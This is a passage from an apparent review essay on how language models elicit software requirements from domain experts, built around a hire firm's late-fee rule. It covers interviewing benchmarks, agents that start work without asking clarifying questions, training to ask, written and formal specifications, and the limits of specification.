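| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.38 → 5.73 | 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.35 → 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.76 → 5.46 | 0.19 → 0.20 | 0.33 → 0.55 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.86 → 4.53 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.20 → 4.52 | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.25 |

DeepSeek V3.2 had the best IRE, 0.32, uncovering about a third of the implicit requirements without written reasoning. Reasoning lowered the IRE of four models and raised that of three, mostly by very little. For six of the seven, the IRE and the length of the interview changed in the same direction. Reasoning raised every model's TKQR, but this measure can be misleadingly high for short interviews, because a model that asks one good question and then stops gets a perfect score of 1.

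The models were also poor at judging when to stop. GLM-4.7 ended its interviews after about four turns, with most of the requirements still hidden. GPT-5.2 without written reasoning almost always used all 20 turns but uncovered only 13% of the requirements. An interviewer with a good idea of what was missing would have kept going where GLM-4.7 stopped, and would have changed the subject where GPT-5.2 didn't.

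Almost no model uncovered any style requirements, and none uncovered more than 1% of them. This resembles the case where the right rule is missing from the list of candidates, because even skilful questions about content will never reveal that the customer wants a dark background. The failure is so uniform that it might partly come from the judging, so someone should check the result against the transcripts.

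Clarifying questions had a lower ESR than probing ones, but ESR is biased towards probing because it counts only requirements that the customer has not stated. At the hire firm, "Does invoicing close a hire even if the customer disputes the invoice?" is a clarifying question, and probably the most valuable one. The figures for this comparison also look incomplete, because they cover 437 questions by GPT-5.2, whereas 101 interviews of nearly 20 turns each should contain about 2,000.

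Jin and colleagues checked the simulated customer against 33 interviews with people about software for a hair salon and a chain of ski resorts. They replayed the interviewers' turns and compared what the model revealed with what the person had revealed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73, so the simulator imitates those people fairly well turn by turn. But it never forgets a requirement, and unlike the hire firm's expert, it would never mention disputes while answering a question about something else. The researchers also did not have human analysts conduct the same 101 interviews, so an IRE of 0.32 may or may not be worse than a person's.

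### Good questions without a good interview

A model's individual questions compare well with people's. For *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) collected 14 interviews in which trained interviewers asked people how they find a flat, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. They picked 20 of the interviewers' follow-up questions, gave GPT-4o the conversation just before each one, and had it write its own question. People recruited online rated one set or the other on six-point scales, without knowing where the questions came from. GPT-4o's questions averaged 0.2 points higher for relevance, clarity and informativeness, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

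In another comparison, GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote interview questions meant to avoid a particular mistake, such as accepting an unclear answer or asking about several requirements at once. Members of the public rated 128 pairs of questions and preferred GPT-4o's in 87. Only one analyst wrote the human questions, and nobody tried either set in an interview. The ratings therefore measure how promising the questions looked, and some promising questions draw out very little information.

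The interviews suggest why a model can write good questions and still interview badly. Of the 146 follow-up questions that Shen and colleagues found, 104 depended on at most one earlier turn, and 144 on at most four. A model can write most of these questions from the last answer alone. But to ask whether the hire firm intends to keep charging late fees throughout a dispute, it has to connect two remarks many turns apart.

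### Agents that start work without asking

A coding agent can also start work without interviewing the user first. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs. Each task had a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files the agent must not read) were either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and respected every constraint, including any that the request left out.

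With complete instructions, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. These are the results for the other versions:

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
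| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask would usually fail. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how the agents would have done with replies, by replacing each run that included a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, the estimated success rate was 36.6%, up from 12.5%. When constraints were missing, it rose only from 0 to 3.2%, because the agents had rarely asked.

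An agent can't be expected to obey a rule that nobody has stated, so the zero in the last row is less informative than the 4.9% beside it. The agents asked about a missing goal because it got in the way of their work, but they could finish without the constraints and seldom noticed that any were missing. The exception about disputes is similar, because a billing program that ignores it runs without errors, so its programmer has no reason to ask.

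The software around a model also affects how often it asks. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. Differences between models can be just as large. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test of three somewhat older models on underspecified office tasks, with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's work and halfway through Claude's, when the answer might mean redoing several steps.

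### Why models answer instead of asking

Models also rarely ask for missing information in ordinary chat. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The seven models tested, from one with 8 billion weights to the leading commercial systems, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of these incomplete requests. Larger models did not clearly ask more often. The researchers attribute this to the later stages of training, which mostly use single replies and reward direct answers.

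Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 60% chance of guessing the late-fee rule correctly and a 95% chance of getting it right after asking one question. If the trainer scores only the next reply, guessing averages 0.60 and asking scores zero, because the reply contains no answer. If the trainer scores the end of the conversation and deducts 0.10 per question, asking averages 0.85 and becomes the better choice. With a deduction of 0.40, asking averages only 0.55, and the model should go back to guessing.

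The right deduction depends on how much people mind being asked questions. Somebody who wants a quick email may find three questions irritating, and a rater comparing two replies may prefer the one that does the task without asking. This is a plausible reason for developers to discourage questions, but there is little evidence for it. Researchers who train models to ask usually count the questions and test the models on simulated users, which don't lose patience.

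Users also contribute to the problem by leaving out what they assume the model already knows. Zhang and colleagues link this to a bias called the curse of knowledge.

### What training to ask has achieved

Training can change how chatbots ask for missing requirements. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes rewarding a model for both when it asks and what it asks, and reports that this raised task success and shortened conversations.

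Zhang and colleagues removed information from complete, real requests, so they knew exactly what was missing. At each point in a conversation, a strong model that could see the missing details proposed several questions, and a simulated user answered them. The researchers scored each question by how many missing details it brought out, plus how well conversations tended to go after it. They then trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to prefer the higher-scoring questions. Because the method compares questions asked at the same point, a good question can get credit even if the rest of the conversation goes badly. The trained model drew out missing information for over 88% of vague requests and did not start asking needless questions about complete ones.

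In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to ask questions about bug reports from which they had removed information. A simulated user answered from the complete report, and a separate coding agent then tried to fix the bug. The researchers tested this on 250 reports.

| Who asked | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
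| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model effectively tied with GPT-5, fixing only three more bugs, but it needed far fewer questions. Its reward had four equal parts. The model had to avoid asking for what the report already said, avoid stock questions, ask for things the user could supply, and concentrate on the kinds of information that most affect success, such as error messages. When the researchers removed the part about what users could supply, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking at all. A user can copy an error message but probably can't say what order a program's internal components run in. Even with the full reward, only 37% of the model's questions counted as answerable, meaning that the complete report contained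 the answer, though a real user might know more than they wrote down.

Rewards can also teach a model to stop asking questions too soon. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to ask questions to work out what an ambiguous phrase in a dialogue referred to. In one training run, the model gradually stopped asking a second question, and by the end it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

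Both of the larger studies removed information from text that users had written out in full. They show that a model can learn to recover what a person would have said in a more careful message. An expert's unspoken assumptions are harder to recover, because there is no complete text to remove them from.

### Showing cases and drafts

An expert who has never put a rule into words may still recognise a wrong result. The chatbot could describe a case: "A digger was due back on 1 March and came back on 6 March. The customer disputed the invoice until 20 March. The program charges late fees for 19 days. Is that right?" The expert might answer, "Of course not, the fees stop when it's back in the yard." A yes-or-no question can thus lead the expert to state a rule the chatbot hadn't considered.

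Expected information gain can help in choosing which cases to ask about. "Closed" could mean that the machine is back, that the firm has sent the invoice, or that it has sent an invoice that the customer doesn't dispute. If these readings are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. Asking about a case on which one reading disagrees with the other two gains 0.92 bits, and asking about one on which all three agree gains nothing, however realistic the case is. Two cases are enough to tell the readings apart: an overdue machine still on site with an undisputed invoice, and the same machine with a disputed one.

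A draft specification gives the expert more to react to, but also more to overlook. *Agent4RE* (Tang, Li and Runkler, 2026) provides the closest evidence on drafts. It describes a system in which several language models interview, write and revise, tested on 50 software projects that already had human-written specifications. In the basic version, one model interviews another that plays the stakeholder and answers from a project summary and its own general knowledge. A simulated stakeholder at the hire firm would probably answer that a hire closes when the machine comes back.

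In another version, experienced software engineers commented on the draft before the system revised it. Three developers rated the results on a scale from 1 to 4. When the system used GPT-5, the basic version averaged 2.92, a version that criticised its own drafts 3.12, and the version with human comments 3.29. This is weak evidence about experts because the engineers, although they gave only brief hints, could see the finished specification that the draft was supposed to match. The hire firm's expert has no such document. Tang and colleagues also used language models as judges, and GPT-4.1 gave the self-criticised drafts a perfect average of 4.00, so a model's approval can't replace the expert's.

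Drafts are also risky because models tend to keep parts of their early attempts after the facts have changed. A sensible order for the hire firm's chatbot would be to ask open questions first, then show a few cases where its candidate rules give different results, and show a draft last. Whether this works with real experts is an open question. Jin and colleagues knew of only one earlier study in which a language model interviewed people about requirements over several turns, and its participants were students working through two scenarios.

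## Turning a conversation into a specification that can be checked

A draft can do more than prompt the expert's objections. If the chatbot revises it after every message and reads it again before every reply, the draft becomes the domain model, kept in a document outside the chatbot. Each turn then has two steps:

D_t = Update(D_{t−1}, m_t)  and  r_t = Reply(D_t, m_t)

Here m_t is the expert's latest message, D_t is the document after the revision, and r_t is the chatbot's reply. When the expert mentions disputes, the update rewrites the line that defines "closed". From then on, the model reads one current definition instead of the two remarks, and the expert can read it too.

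This method is weakest when the document has to be updated. If the model doesn't revise the definition of "closed" to reflect the remark about disputes, every later reply will be based on the old rule. The transcript is therefore worth keeping too, so that somebody can check the document against it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review, recommends a version of this for coding agents that have lost track of what the user wants. Somebody gathers the settled requirements into one specification, which replaces everything said earlier, and a new run starts from it. The new run also gets a record of the work so far, such as changed files and failed tests, and an instruction about what to do next. Jarmak keeps the record separate from the specification because a requirement governs future work, whereas a failed test is an observation, and the test itself may be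 faulty.

This advice is to restart when the agent again proposes a design the user has rejected, or explains a fault using an assumption the user has corrected. The conversation's length alone is a poor guide. Jarmak also warns that consolidation is harmful when it "silently turns ambiguity into authority". For example, if the hire firm hasn't decided whether to charge late fees during a dispute, the document should list the question as open.

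There is little evidence for this advice. It rests mainly on tests by Laban and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell over many turns but did not test coding agents. Jarmak adds records of 199 agent runs, in which guidance given twenty turns earlier did not appear in any of 1,705 passages of visible reasoning. But an instruction can affect what a model does without appearing in its reasoning, and Jarmak cites no trial that compared restarted agents with agents that carried on.

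### Writing the specification before the program

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of an external specification, using ProgramBench, a set of 200 command-line programs. An agent receives the documentation and a program that it can run but whose code it can't see, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Normally one agent explores the old program and writes the new one in a single run.

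In SpecFirst, a first agent only explores the old program. It tries empty inputs, wrong inputs and unusual combinations of options, and records what it finds in SPEC.md under six headings, such as "Output format" and "Edge cases". A second agent starts with a fresh context, reads the file and writes the new program. It can still run the old program if something in the file is unclear. The table shows the average share of hidden tests that the new programs passed.

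| Model | One agent | Specification first | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 130% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 51% |

The gains range from 2.7 to 7.2 points, and all are statistically significant. The paper's headline figures of 6.9 to 21.3% are relative gains. With GPT-5.5, the share of new programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%.

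One failure in the ordinary set-up resembles the lost remark about disputes. A GPT-5.5 agent rebuilding gomplate, a tool that fills in templates, read the complete list of function groups at turn 4. Six of the groups never appeared again in its reasoning or commands. The finished program lacked all six, and 126 tests failed.

Some of the improvement might come from the extra work rather than from the written file. Chen and colleagues reply that a larger budget would not have helped, because the single agents stopped on their own, typically after using 2 to 18% of their allowed turns. But they didn't test single agents that were told to keep exploring, which would be the fairer comparison.

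They also examined 50 failed tests by hand. In 52% of them, SPEC.md described the behaviour correctly and the second agent still got it wrong. In 40%, the file left the behaviour out, described it wrongly or was too vague. So a good written model of the domain solves only part of the problem, because the agent may still fail to apply it.

The old program was also a much easier source to learn from than a person. It produced the same output for the same input every time, and it was right by definition because the task was to copy it. If the hire firm has an old billing program, an agent could explore it the same way to find out how it handles disputed invoices, but the firm would still have to say whether it wants that behaviour.

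### The late-fee rule as a precondition and a postcondition

SPEC.md is ordinary prose, so software can't reliably check it for gaps and contradictions. A formal specification makes such checks possible. A common form pairs a precondition, which must be true before an operation runs, with a postcondition, which must be true afterwards.

Suppose the hire firm's billing program runs once a night for each hire h. On night d, fee is the total of late fees before the run, fee′ is the total afterwards, and rate is the fee for one day.

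- Precondition: the machine has gone out on hire, and the program has not yet run for h on night d.
- Postcondition: if d > due(h) and not Closed(h, d), then fee′ = fee + rate. Otherwise fee′ = fee.

In the earlier case, the digger was due back on 1 March and came back on 6 March. Suppose there is now a late fee of £40 a day. The firm sends the invoice on the day of return, the customer disputes it at once, and the firm settles the dispute on 21 March. Under the expert's first definition, the hire closes on 6 March, so the program charges for the four nights from 2 to 5 March, or £160. Under the corrected definition, it charges for nineteen nights, or £760. The extra £600 covers fifteen nights when the digger was already back in the firm's yard.

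Putting the corrected definition into the postcondition shows why. The program now adds a fee whenever

d > due(h) and (not Invoiced(h, d) or Disputed(h, d))

This condition omits the return of the machine, and the program will apply only what is in the condition. People can talk about late fees for an hour without noticing the omission, because each of them silently assumes that returning the machine matters.

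A checker can turn the omission into a question, if somebody first writes down a property that they expect to hold:

Returned(h, d) → fee′ = fee

This means that the program adds no fee on a night when the machine is back. The analyst also writes down a fact about the firm, which is that it has always sent the invoice by the night the machine comes back:

Returned(h, d) → Invoiced(h, d)

The property follows from the first definition. If the machine is back, the firm has sent the invoice, so the hire is closed and the fee stays the same. After the correction, the proof fails because an invoiced hire may still be in dispute. A checker that looks for counterexamples would produce an overdue hire with the machine back, the invoice sent and a dispute open. The obvious question for the expert is whether a customer should keep paying for a machine she has already returned. If not, the condition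 for adding a fee needs "and not Returned(h, d)".

The checker can only test a property it is given. An analyst could supply one, and so could the chatbot, whose assumptions from training become useful when it writes them down as properties to test.

### Asking questions before writing the formal version

In *Eliciting Specifications* (October 2026), Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues tested whether asking questions first helps models write preconditions and postconditions. They used all 189 specification tasks in the Verina benchmark, 108 basic and 81 advanced. Each task describes a small function in words, such as one that finds the longest opening shared by two lists of characters. The model has to write the specification in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check.

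The process had five steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the description and listed the points it left undecided.
2. It asked up to three questions in one version of the experiment and up to ten in another.
3. A separate copy of Sonnet 4.6 played the developer. It saw the reference solution, including the correct specification, and the tests. It could answer in at most three sentences, without Lean code or formulas.
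4. The model that had asked the questions wrote a fuller description in prose.
5. A final model, which had not seen the conversation, translated this description into Lean.

For comparison, the final model also wrote a specification directly from the original description. A specification counted as correct only if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well-formed) and passed Verina's checks on both conditions. For a postcondition, the checks test whether it rejects wrong results (soundness) and accepts right ones (completeness). The brackets in the table give the 95% confidence interval for the change, in percentage points.

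| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to three questions | Up to ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% (−10.1 to +4.8) | 56.1% (−12.2 to +3.7) |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% (0.0 to +12.7) | 65.6% (0.0 to +12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% (−0.5 to +10.1) | 64.6% (−1.1 to +10.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% (−5.8 to +6.9) | 60.3% (−10.6 to +4.2) |

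The clearest improvement came when Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and GPT-5.6 wrote the Lean. With up to three questions, this pair solved 24 tasks that GPT-5.6 had failed alone, and failed 12 that GPT-5.6 had solved alone. If the questions made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time. The evidence that questions helped is therefore suggestive at best, and the evidence that they harmed Sonnet 4.6 is weaker. The intervals also don't account for variation between repeated runs of the same task.

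Sonnet 4.6 did worse with questions, mostly on postconditions. With up to three questions, it wrote 13 fewer sound postconditions and 7 fewer complete ones than without questions. With up to ten, it wrote 19 fewer sound ones and 15 fewer complete ones. This was probably partly because the longer descriptions were harder to express in Lean. Without questions, 162 of its specifications compiled, compared with 147 with up to three questions and 145 with up to ten. Among those that compiled, the share that was correct rose from 70% without questions to 74% with up to three and 73% with up to ten. These percentages cover different sets of tasks, so they only weakly suggest that the questions improved the content of the specifications while making it harder to write in Lean.

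One task shows a question doing what it should. The function had to average two whole numbers, a and b. GPT-5.6 alone wrote the postcondition

a + b − 1 ≤ 2 × result ≤ a + b + 1

For inputs 1 and 0, this postcondition accepts 1 as well as the intended answer, 0. In the version with questions, Sonnet 4.6 asked whether the postcondition should give a range or an exact value. The simulated developer chose exact whole-number division, and GPT-5.6 then wrote result = (a + b)/2, which is correct.

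In the task about two lists of characters, Sonnet 4.6 asked how many clauses the postcondition should have and what each one was. The simulated developer listed all five, though no hire clerk could say how many clauses the late-fee rule has. Gemini 3.8 Flash's first version, written without the developer's answer, had no demonstrable mistake, but Verina could not decide some of the checks on it. The answer led Gemini to a form that Verina could check.

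The experiment therefore measures how well models can get information from somebody who already has a complete formal answer, and can't show how well they would do with a real expert. Allaham and colleagues suggest hiding parts of the reference from the simulated developer and adding inconsistent answers, to see how quickly the benefit fades. They also did not compare the model's questions with a fixed list, so the results can't show that the model chose good questions. The results also can't show that GPT-5.6 makes better use of the same answers than Sonnet 4.6, because the researchers ran new conversations for each pairing.

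### Reading the formula back in plain language

Even a correct postcondition is of little use to an expert who can't read it. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) address this by translating each formula back into ordinary language. The formulas are in signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities change over time, and their users write requirements for systems such as cars, drones and smart homes.

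One requirement was that a projector's blackout blind must stay closed for the next five minutes. A small model translated this as

F_[0,300] blind_closed

where F means "at some moment" and the brackets give the time in seconds. The system restated the formula as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objected that one instant was not enough. On its second attempt, the model replaced F with G, which means "at every moment", and the user accepted the result without having seen a formula.

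The part of the system that writes the restatement is given only the formula. If it were also given the original requirement, it might repeat that instead and hide the model's mistake.

Ye and Yin tested seven models on 500 requirements written by experts. In the main test a program decided whether each restatement matched the requirement and, if it did not, wrote a correction, for up to ten rounds. They also ran 280 sessions with real users. These are the results for five of the models:

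| Model | First formula correct | Accepted by the program | Accepted by real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% |

The paper calls the program's acceptance rate "accuracy". This is nearly right, because experts who examined 634 accepted formulas found only five wrong. Specific corrections helped much more than another attempt. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% with specific corrections and 89.9% when told only that its formula was wrong. Corrections hardly helped the smallest model.

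The figures for real users are less informative, because each model had only 40 requirements and the paper reports whether users accepted the formulas but not whether the formulas were correct. Careless approval lowers accuracy. When Ye and Yin made their program accept 10% of wrong formulas, the apparent success rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose to 92.0%, while the share of formulas that were correct fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. A busy expert who approves formulas without checking them would have a similar effect.

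Restatement can also fail to reveal what a rule leaves out. An accurate restatement of the corrected late-fee rule would be: "Each night after the due date, the program adds a day's fee if the firm has not sent the invoice or the customer disputes it." The expert might well approve this, because it contains nothing false and doesn't mention the return of the machine. Only 43 of the 500 requirements lacked necessary information, and for those the program that judged the restatements had a completed version to compare them with, which the hire firm's expert does not have. The expert is more likely to object to a worked case, such as the customer who owes £760 for a digger already in the yard.

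### Rules that nobody has settled

The expert may also look at the £760 and say, "I don't know." In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that mathematically verifies software, describes this as normal. When he asks clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they say they haven't thought about that situation. If he explains the other consequences of allowing it, they haven't thought about those either, and they ask how long the process will take.

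Better memory wouldn't solve this, because the expert hasn't given the chatbot an answer to remember. Dodds expects AI to make proofs easy to produce. He thinks people will verify the few kinds of system that are easy to specify and then get stuck, because AI can't tell them what to want from the others.

He also makes the stronger claim that many systems have no precise and coherent specification to discover. The most useful formal specifications, he says, tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe a system with a clear boundary, the people concerned agree on them, and they change little as the system develops. Specifications for compilers and cryptographic libraries fit this description, but those for web browsers and word processors do not.

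Dodds's main example is the PDF format, which has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. Users blame the program when a file won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. For most files in a large collection, nobody can say whether they are valid. Galois spent several years on a formal specification, but Dodds says it neither matched what real PDF readers do nor defined what they should do.

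How far this applies to the hire firm depends on who has the authority to decide. Nobody can order all the makers of PDF readers to behave alike, but the firm's owner can settle the late-fee rule in an afternoon. For much of the firm's business, then, a question has no settled answer only because nobody has decided it yet. The stronger claim is more convincing where the firm wants to keep its discretion, for example over what counts as fair wear on a digger, because a precise rule there might be worse than none.

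Asking also has some value when the expert can't answer. Dodds mentions a cliché of his profession that writing the specification uncovers most of the bugs. The hire firm has no policy on disputed late fees, and would probably prefer to learn this before a customer complains. A chatbot can make the questions easier to produce, but each one still takes the expert's time.

### Partial specifications and tests

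Dodds observes that most systems satisfy some formal specification in their core, even if nobody can say what they should do outside it, so he doesn't conclude that people should give up on specifications. The hire firm could specify exactly how to calculate fees and leave fair wear to a manager's judgment.

The precondition provides a tidy way to do this for cases that the firm hasn't settled. Adding the clause

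not (Returned(h, d) and Disputed(h, d))

removes hires with a returned machine and an open dispute from those the program may process. A clerk handles them until the firm decides. The specification is then incomplete, but it makes no false promise, and anyone who reads it can see which decision is missing.

Hillel Wayne, in *using formal methods*, also defends incomplete specifications. He argues that going from 95% correct to 99% takes much more work than going from 85% to 95%, so he aims for the range where a little work helps most and accepts that some bugs will remain. This is sensible for a hire firm but would be a poor policy for an aircraft.

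Tests are the most familiar kind of partial specification. A test for the late-fee rule could pair the digger from March with the correct total, which an expert can confirm without reading any logic. Dodds likes tests because they are useful right away and take developers little effort. The newsletter *Computer Things* adds the condition that a test counts as a specification only if it changes exactly when the requirements change. A test of how the billing program arranges its data internally would fail this condition, since a programmer might have to rewrite the test after tidying the code.

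Each test covers only one case. If the machine is still on site in every test of a disputed hire, a program can pass all the tests and still charge customers for machines in the yard. A postcondition covers every case, including those nobody has considered, which also makes it harder for experts to approve. It makes sense to use both, with the expert confirming individual cases and a checker looking for places where the postcondition conflicts with those cases.

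### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what people want. It also assumes that the stated facts about the domain are true. Slides by the computer scientist Daniel Jackson illustrate this with the Airbus A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. In his simplified version, the requirement was to disable a braking system exactly when the aircraft was in the air, and the specification was to disable it exactly when the wheels were not turning. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if an aircraft's wheels fail to turn exactly when it is in the air, but on the wet runway that day the wheels at first slid without turning properly. The software satisfied the specification (S in Zave and Jackson's relation), but the assumption about the domain (K) was false.

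Keeping the program consistent with its specification also takes effort. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* describes two reliable methods, generating the program from the specification and proving that a separately written program matches it. Both require a far more detailed specification than people would otherwise write. According to the article, a specification without such a link to the code is still worth having. The hire firm would probably have to settle for one and use tests to catch the differences.

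The firm's assumption about invoices could fail in the same way as the one about wheels. Even if the firm abolished late fees during disputes, the proof that nobody pays for a returned machine would depend on the firm sending the invoice the day the machine comes back. If the clerks send all their invoices on Fridays, a customer who returns an overdue digger on Monday will pay for four more nights. The expert may believe that invoices go out on the day of return, so further questions might not reveal the mistake, but comparing the return and invoice dates of last month's hires would.
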